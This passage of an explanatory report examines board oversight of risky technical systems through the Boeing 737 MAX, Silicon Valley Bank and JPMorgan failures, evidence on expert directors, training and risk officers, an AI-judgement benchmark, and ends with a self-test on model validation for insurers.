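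Press accounts of the panel's findings differ in emphasis. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reports that Boeing withheld key information and that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand the system. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) gives more weight to the agency's limited involvement, which left it unable to assess what Boeing proposed. According to Insurance Journal (2019), the panel also found "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" on the new design.

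The panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf. The House committee obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents said they had experienced such pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it. Employees who had felt pressure may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew much more. In December 2018 its staff estimated that without a correction to MCAS, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA had already told airlines to remind pilots of the procedure for stopping unwanted movements of the tail, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The Ethiopian Airlines crash came three months after the estimate.

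### The shareholders' case against Boeing's directors

In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed shareholders to pursue most of their claims against Boeing's directors. Judge Morgan Zurn applied the *Caremark* duty, which requires directors to set up a reporting system and pay attention to it. As The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) explains, the shareholders had sufficiently alleged that the board breached both parts of this duty, by failing to set up any way of overseeing safety before the Lion Air crash and by ignoring warning signs between the two crashes.

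On the first point, the complaint described a board with no committee responsible for aircraft safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to report safety problems to the board. Managers sometimes mentioned safety, but their reports focused on production and the business. As in the Blue Bell case, the court did not accept a regulator and internal safety procedures as a substitute for the board's own oversight.

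On the second point, Boeing's directors held their first call about the Lion Air crash 25 days after it happened, and attendance was optional. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had told them the aircraft was safe. According to the complaint, they treated the crash mainly as a problem for the company's reputation and did not investigate whether the MAX had a fault.

The court was deciding only whether the case could continue, so it assumed that the shareholders' allegations were true. It dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, according to *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson. The parties then settled for $237.5 million, as JD Supra's *Boeing’s Board Agrees to $237.5 Million* reports. The directors' insurers paid the settlement, and no court decided whether the directors had breached their duties.

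### Was ignorance the cause?

One reading of these cases is that the people at the top did not understand the technology and should have learned more about it. The Silicon Valley Bank case supports this reading best. The bank's board approved a statement of risk appetite that tested only for a fall in interest rates, which was a mistake even if nobody hid anything from the directors. In 2022 supervisors told the incoming chair that the board lacked experience of large banks. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) similarly concluded that directors and senior managers had not appreciated how the bank's risks added up.

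The JPMorgan case also offers some support. In 2012, Bloomberg reported that none of the three directors on the bank's risk committee had recently worked in banking or managed financial risk.

But in every case some people did understand. By the end of January 2012, the JPMorgan trader at the centre of the case was warning his manager about the size of the positions. Silicon Valley Bank's auditors had doubts about its models more than two years before it failed, and the Boeing engineer identified the weakness in MCAS almost three years before the first crash. The chief executives also had relevant backgrounds. Dimon had run large banks for more than a decade, and Muilenburg had trained as an aerospace engineer.

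The direction of the changes suggests that incentives mattered more than misunderstanding. JPMorgan adopted its new model, and Silicon Valley Bank its new assumptions about deposits and cash, when the existing figures were over a limit or short of a requirement. Every change made the bank's position look better. If the changes had been innocent mistakes by people who did not understand their models, some should have made it look worse. The German banks that underestimated defaults when doing so saved them capital showed the same bias.

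This does not prove that anyone was dishonest. SR 11-7 had warned that people seldom dispute a model whose results favour them. If they correct only the models with unfavourable results, the reported risk will usually fall, even if every fault they find is real. The Federal Reserve could not determine why Silicon Valley Bank's management changed its assumptions about cash.

Information also failed to reach people who could have used it. JPMorgan's investment office did not pass on what it knew, and at Silicon Valley Bank reports of the breaches reached a committee but went no further. Boeing kept some facts from the FAA, and the groups that received the others did not put them together. Robodebt was closer to deliberate concealment, since a senior manager misled other officials about whether the scheme still used averaging.

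Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors knew about the breaches, earned no bonus from the bank's profits, and had a team of about 20 by 2021, but they still waited for more evidence. Neither ignorance nor pay explains that delay very well. The FAA made a similar choice after the Lion Air crash, when it had an estimate of further crashes but expected pilots to cope until the new software arrived. In both cases, officials required far more evidence to intervene than to let things continue.

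The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also found several parts to the Boeing failure. *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) lists engineers' faulty assumptions, management's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Only the first is mainly a failure of understanding. In other cases the committee described, FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected, and more expertise would not have helped.

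These three cases cannot show how often such problems occur, because governments investigate banks that fail and aircraft that crash, not a bank that adopted a less cautious model and turned out to be right. Investigators who know the outcome can also easily pick out the email that mattered from thousands that did not.

These cases give some idea of where a better-informed director would have made a difference. At Silicon Valley Bank, a director who understood that rising rates reduce the value of long-term bonds could have objected to the risk appetite statement in any year, using only the board's papers. At JPMorgan, a director could have asked which positions the traders had closed, but only after being told that the limit had been breached and the model replaced.

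Of the three boards, Boeing's had the least chance to catch the problem before the first crash, because nobody brought it to the directors. Within weeks of the crash, newspapers had described MCAS, and any director could have asked how many sensors it used. The settlement required Boeing to appoint another director with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety, and an ombudsperson to hear concerns from the employees who do certification work for the FAA. The ombudsperson may prove more useful, because even an expert director could not have asked about the engineer's 2015 email without some way of learning that it existed.

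## How much overseers must know themselves and what they can delegate

Boeing's settlement added another expert to its board. APRA wants boards to understand AI well enough to challenge management, while US bank supervisors rely on "objective experts" who need not be directors. A company with limited time and money has to decide whether to spend them on teaching its directors, recruiting better-informed ones, strengthening its reviewers or restricting what its systems may do.

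### Four positions

APRA, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority and the EU through DORA all expect the whole board to have some technical understanding. The best argument for this is that every director votes, and those who can't follow the discussion have to copy someone else's vote. If only one of twelve directors is informed, that director's opinion effectively decides the vote.

The US Congress has twice chosen to rely on a few experts on boards. Since 2002 listed companies have had to disclose whether their audit committee includes a financial expert, and since 2010 large banks have needed at least one risk management expert on a board risk committee. One reason to rely on experts is that expertise takes years to acquire. A director who learns what a proxy is in a short course still won't have learned to notice when a technical answer is wrong.

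Others would rely on independent reviewers with the power to force changes. The US banking agencies take this approach to bank models, the White House accord applies it to AI developers, and Apollo Research, which would do some of the reviewing, supports it too. Even an expert director spends only a few days a month on the company and cannot rerun its tests. Silicon Valley Bank's internal auditors had already found faults in its interest-rate models but could not get anyone to fix them.

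The last group thinks AI is too poorly understood for any of this to be enough, so firm limits must come first. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI. The statement concerns only the most powerful future systems, but its reasoning can apply to others. If developers cannot predict how a model will behave, neither can directors or reviewers, however well informed. A rule that an agent may not move money, for example, protects customers even if nobody understands the agent.

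### Expert directors at banks

Researchers have studied directors' financial expertise for much longer than their AI expertise, and the results are discouraging. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) examined US banks around the 2008 financial crisis. In an earlier summary, Minton and colleagues explained that they compared each bank's risk and performance from 2003 to 2008 with the share of financial experts among its independent directors (those who did not work for the bank).

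Banks with more experts took more risk before the crisis. They performed slightly better than other banks at first and much worse once the crisis began. In a 2010 version of the paper, the link between expertise and poor results in the crisis was stronger at larger banks.

The study can't show that the experts caused the risk, since a bank that planned to take more risk may have recruited directors who understood it. Minton and colleagues thought the experts had supported risks that looked good for shareholders at the time, and rejected the idea that powerful chief executives had simply picked experts to approve their plans. Shareholders keep the profits when a risky loan succeeds, but creditors and the public may bear part of the loss when many such loans fail.

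That explanation is less convincing for German cooperative banks, which belong to their members and have no stock market investors to please. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, studied 200 of these banks from 2004 to 2009. Again, more financial expertise on the supervisory board was associated with more risk, but not with better performance. Froneberg and colleagues suggest that entrepreneurs on these boards were overconfident.

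Neither study measured expertise in AI, and knowing how to make money from loans is different from knowing how to test a model. Still, expertise improves a director's ability to judge a risk without making them more cautious. Someone who has spent a career selling AI may spot a bad test and also be keen to approve the system. A board interviewing such a candidate could ask them to describe a system they stopped.

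There is little evidence on the effects of directors' AI expertise. Researchers at MIT's Center for Information Systems Research reported in 2025 that companies with boards experienced in digital technology and AI had a return on equity about 11 percentage points higher than their peers. But successful companies may find it easier to attract such directors, and return on equity measures profit, not safety. Expert boards at American banks were also associated with slightly better results until the crisis.

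Consultancies' opinion surveys cannot show whether better-informed boards make better decisions. *Boards put AI investments at risk due to lack of knowledge* (Hodge, 2026) reports on a PwC survey in which directors appeared not to understand how AI works or creates value. This may well be true, but PwC sells advice to companies with that problem.

### Whether training helps

If experts don't guarantee caution, a company might train all its directors instead. The closest large body of evidence concerns consumers. *Financial Literacy, Financial Education, and Downstream Financial Behaviors* (Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer, 2014) combined the results of 201 studies. Financial education explained only 0.1% of the variation in people's financial behaviour, a correlation of about 0.03. If half of all people made a sensible choice, an effect of this size would mean that about 51.6% of those who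 had taken a course made it, compared with 48.4% of those who had not.

Even long courses had almost no effect on behaviour after 20 months. The researchers saw more promise in teaching people just before they make a particular decision. Kaiser and colleagues (2022) later reviewed 76 experiments, all randomised, and found larger effects on behaviour and no clear sign that they faded quickly.

These results are a reason to time board training carefully. They don't show that it is useless, because directors are generally better educated than the people studied and have staff to help them. An hour on training objectives in the week before a vote on a lending agent is probably worth more than a half-day seminar the previous spring.

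Directors may also think they understand a system when they don't. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of some of the devices and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell because trying to explain the devices had revealed gaps they had not noticed. The first experiment had only 16 participants, all graduate students at Yale, but the effect recurred in later experiments with other groups.

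People overrated their understanding of mechanisms much more than their knowledge of facts, procedures or stories. A director may therefore judge correctly how well they know the approval process and the relevant law but still overrate how well they understand the model. This overconfidence was strongest for devices with visible parts, so it may be weaker for a neural network, which few people expect to understand.

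A chair can use the same method in a board meeting by asking each director, before the vote, to write three or four sentences on what the system was trained to do and how it could fail. This takes five minutes and shows the board's understanding better than asking whether everyone is comfortable with the paper.

### Strong reviewers and firm limits

The evidence on powerful risk managers is more encouraging. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored about 70 large US banks on the strength of their risk management. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive and was paid well relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and included an independent director with banking experience.

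During the crisis, banks that had high scores beforehand had fewer bad loans, better results and lower tail risk, which is the risk of rare but very large losses. The researchers measured tail risk as a bank's average share price fall on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year also went with lower tail risk in the next.

A cautious chief executive might both pay the risk officer well and avoid risky loans, so the risk officer may not deserve all the credit. The score also includes directors' banking experience, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the reviewers' power from that of the board's knowledge. But the finding is consistent with the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, which had no chief risk officer for most of 2022.

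Stated limits also seem to help. In *Risk governance*, Gontarek and Belghitar (2018) found that US banks whose boards adopted risk appetite practices performed better and had lower tail risk. These banks adopted the practices after regulators intervened, and other changes at the same time may have contributed. Banks can also measure many of their risks in dollars, which is seldom possible with an AI agent's conduct.

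How well a limit works depends on the people who enforce it. When Silicon Valley Bank exceeded its limit on interest-rate risk, managers got back under it by changing an assumption. Somebody must also understand the system well enough to choose the right limit. For example, a ban on moving money would not stop an AI agent from giving a customer false information about a debt.

The argument for putting limits first is strongest when a single failure would be catastrophic. If a board could accept a failure only once in a billion uses, the 3/n rule would require three billion trials without a failure. No reviewer could supply that evidence, and directors couldn't make up for its absence with their own judgment, so the board would have to restrict what the system can reach or reject the system. For a system that sorts customer emails, the same policy would give up useful services to prevent mistakes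 that staff could easily correct.

On this evidence, a company should strengthen its reviewers before it recruits an expert director. The studies are observational, cover only banks and don't involve modern AI, so a good study of AI oversight could change that order. An expert is still useful, especially to explain the reviewers' findings to the rest of the board. But the other directors must know enough to notice when the expert and the reviewers disagree, and to ask why.

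### AI advisers

An AI model might supply some of the missing expertise very cheaply. According to *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), some directors already use generative AI to get through their board papers and draft challenging questions for management.

It is less clear whether a model can judge the replies. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a similar skill, judging proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was confident that one was clearly better, and an AI model has to pick the same one.

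The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human expert would agree 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The other models scored close enough to 50% that they may have been guessing. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the best on general tests of AI agents.

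The comparison favours the humans in one respect. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had talked to each other before settling their scores, while the models could not. One of the test's developers accepted that it would be more precise to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough for a person or a model to form a considered opinion.

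Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question they had been shown. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but boards often have to choose between two answers to the same question.

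A director who asks a model to compare two plans should ask twice, reversing the order the second time, and ignore the advice if the answer changes. Removing management's recommendation first is also sensible, because a model's assessment of how well a paper answers management's question may not reveal that management asked the wrong one.

Newer models still fall short of skilled staff on some everyday work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried those two models and four others on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees.

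For now, AI advisers are most useful for work that a director can check. A model can compare the board paper with the validator's original report and list every caveat the board paper omits, and the director can then look up each one. It can also calculate how high a system's failure rate could be even if a test found no failures. It should not decide whether that rate is acceptable. It also should not be the only reviewer of a system built on a model from the same company, because it may share the system's mistakes. Directors who rely on an AI model may also lack legal protection, because the Delaware statute that protects directors who rely on experts refers to a "person" chosen with reasonable care, and a court may well decide that an AI model is not one.

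### The minimum, and what a specialist can do

An overseer should be able to explain a few things about each important system without notes or help. Specialists can do the technical work behind those explanations.

| The overseer explains | A specialist can do |
|---|---|
| What the system was trained to do well, with an example of a customer whom that would harm | Trace how the training produced the behaviour |
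| Why its score might rise while its service gets worse | Find and repair faults in the scoring program |
| Which customers and conditions the tests left out | Design and run the tests |
| The highest failure rate that the results allow, and whether the firm can accept it | Calculate that rate when the trials are not independent |
| What would make the firm stop the system, and who would then do the work | Build the controls and rehearse the switch |

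The explanations require no more math than school arithmetic, but they do require knowledge of the business, which directors are more likely to have than the developers are.

The board should not delegate decisions about what the system is for, how much harm is tolerable or who may bear it. If it leaves these to a validator, a technical employee will set the company's risk appetite, probably without meaning to.

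### Checking the delegate

A board that delegates has to judge people whose work it can't do itself. Qualifications are a weak guide, since few people have long experience of testing AI agents. A better check is to give the reviewers an old system whose faults the firm discovered later, with the documents available at the time. Reviewers who miss a fault that caused losses then may also miss similarly serious faults in current systems.

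For an important decision, the board can ask two reviewers to write down their conclusions separately before they talk. Baig and colleagues found that researchers' initial preferences matched each other's only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for judgements in which researchers were strongly confident. The discussions also revealed simple causes of disagreement, such as one person misreading a proposal. Directors who see only an agreed final report can't tell whether the reviewers agreed from the start or one gave way.

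A director can check the reviewers' independence by asking who appoints them, who sets their pay, who can dismiss them, and when they last recommended against a system that management wanted. If they have approved 40 systems out of 40, the firm may be very careful, but the board should read some of the reports to find out.

The board can most easily check whether anyone acts on the reviewers' findings. It needs a list of them that shows when the reviewers raised each one, who must fix it and whether that person has done so. If reviewers raised 20 serious findings last year and managers fixed three, better reviewers would only add to the findings left unfixed. Directors should also meet the reviewers without management present and ask which finding they have repeated most often.

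### A self-test

It is best to write down answers before reading the ones below, because explanations tend to seem obvious afterwards. Directors can ask a colleague to check any arithmetic they get wrong, but they should be able to say what the model learned to predict before they vote.

An insurer receives about 60,000 claims a year, nearly all valid, and wants to pay the valid ones quickly. A vendor trained a model on old claims to predict which ones the insurer's staff had rejected. The insurer tested the model on 600 valid claims from last summer, and it rejected none.

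1. What was the model trained to do well, and how does that differ from what the insurer wants?
2. How many valid claims a year might the model still reject?
3. The vendor had tried 200 versions on the same 600 claims and submitted one that made no mistakes. Does the answer to question 2 still hold?
4. Floods in January bring thousands of claims for water damage. What does the test show about these?
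5. A second model looks for fraud, which occurs in 1% of claims. It flags 90% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones. What share of the flagged claims are fraudulent?
6. In March, the reported number of wrongful rejections falls by half. What should a director ask?
7. The validator works for the head of claims, whose bonus depends on cutting costs. In two years she has reported 14 faults, and managers have fixed two. Can the board rely on her approval?

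**Answers**

1. It was trained to predict what staff did, including their mistakes. If staff wrongly rejected claims from people who wrote poor English, the model will probably do the same and score well for it.
2. Up to about 300. The 3/n rule gives 3/600, or 0.5%, and 0.5% of 60,000 is 300.
3. No. A version that wrongly rejects 1% of valid claims has only a 0.24% chance of a clean result. But if all 200 versions were that bad and their results were independent, there would be about a 38% chance that at least one came through clean. The insurer should test the chosen version on new claims.
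4. Almost nothing, because summer claims probably included little flood damage. Staff should handle the flood claims until someone has tested the model on similar ones.
5. About 15%. Of 60,000 claims, 600 are fraudulent and the model flags 540 of them. It also flags 2,970 of the 59,400 honest claims, so 540 of the 3,510 flagged claims are fraudulent. An investigator who treats every flagged customer as a suspect will be wrong more than five times out of six.
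6. "What did you change?" If managers changed neither the model nor how staff handle its decisions, they may have changed the definition of a wrongful rejection or checked fewer cases. Customers may also have stopped appealing.
7. Not yet. The 14 faults suggest that she is competent, but she is not independent and managers do not heed her. The board should have her report to someone outside the claims department and ask for a date by which managers will fix each of the other 12 faults.
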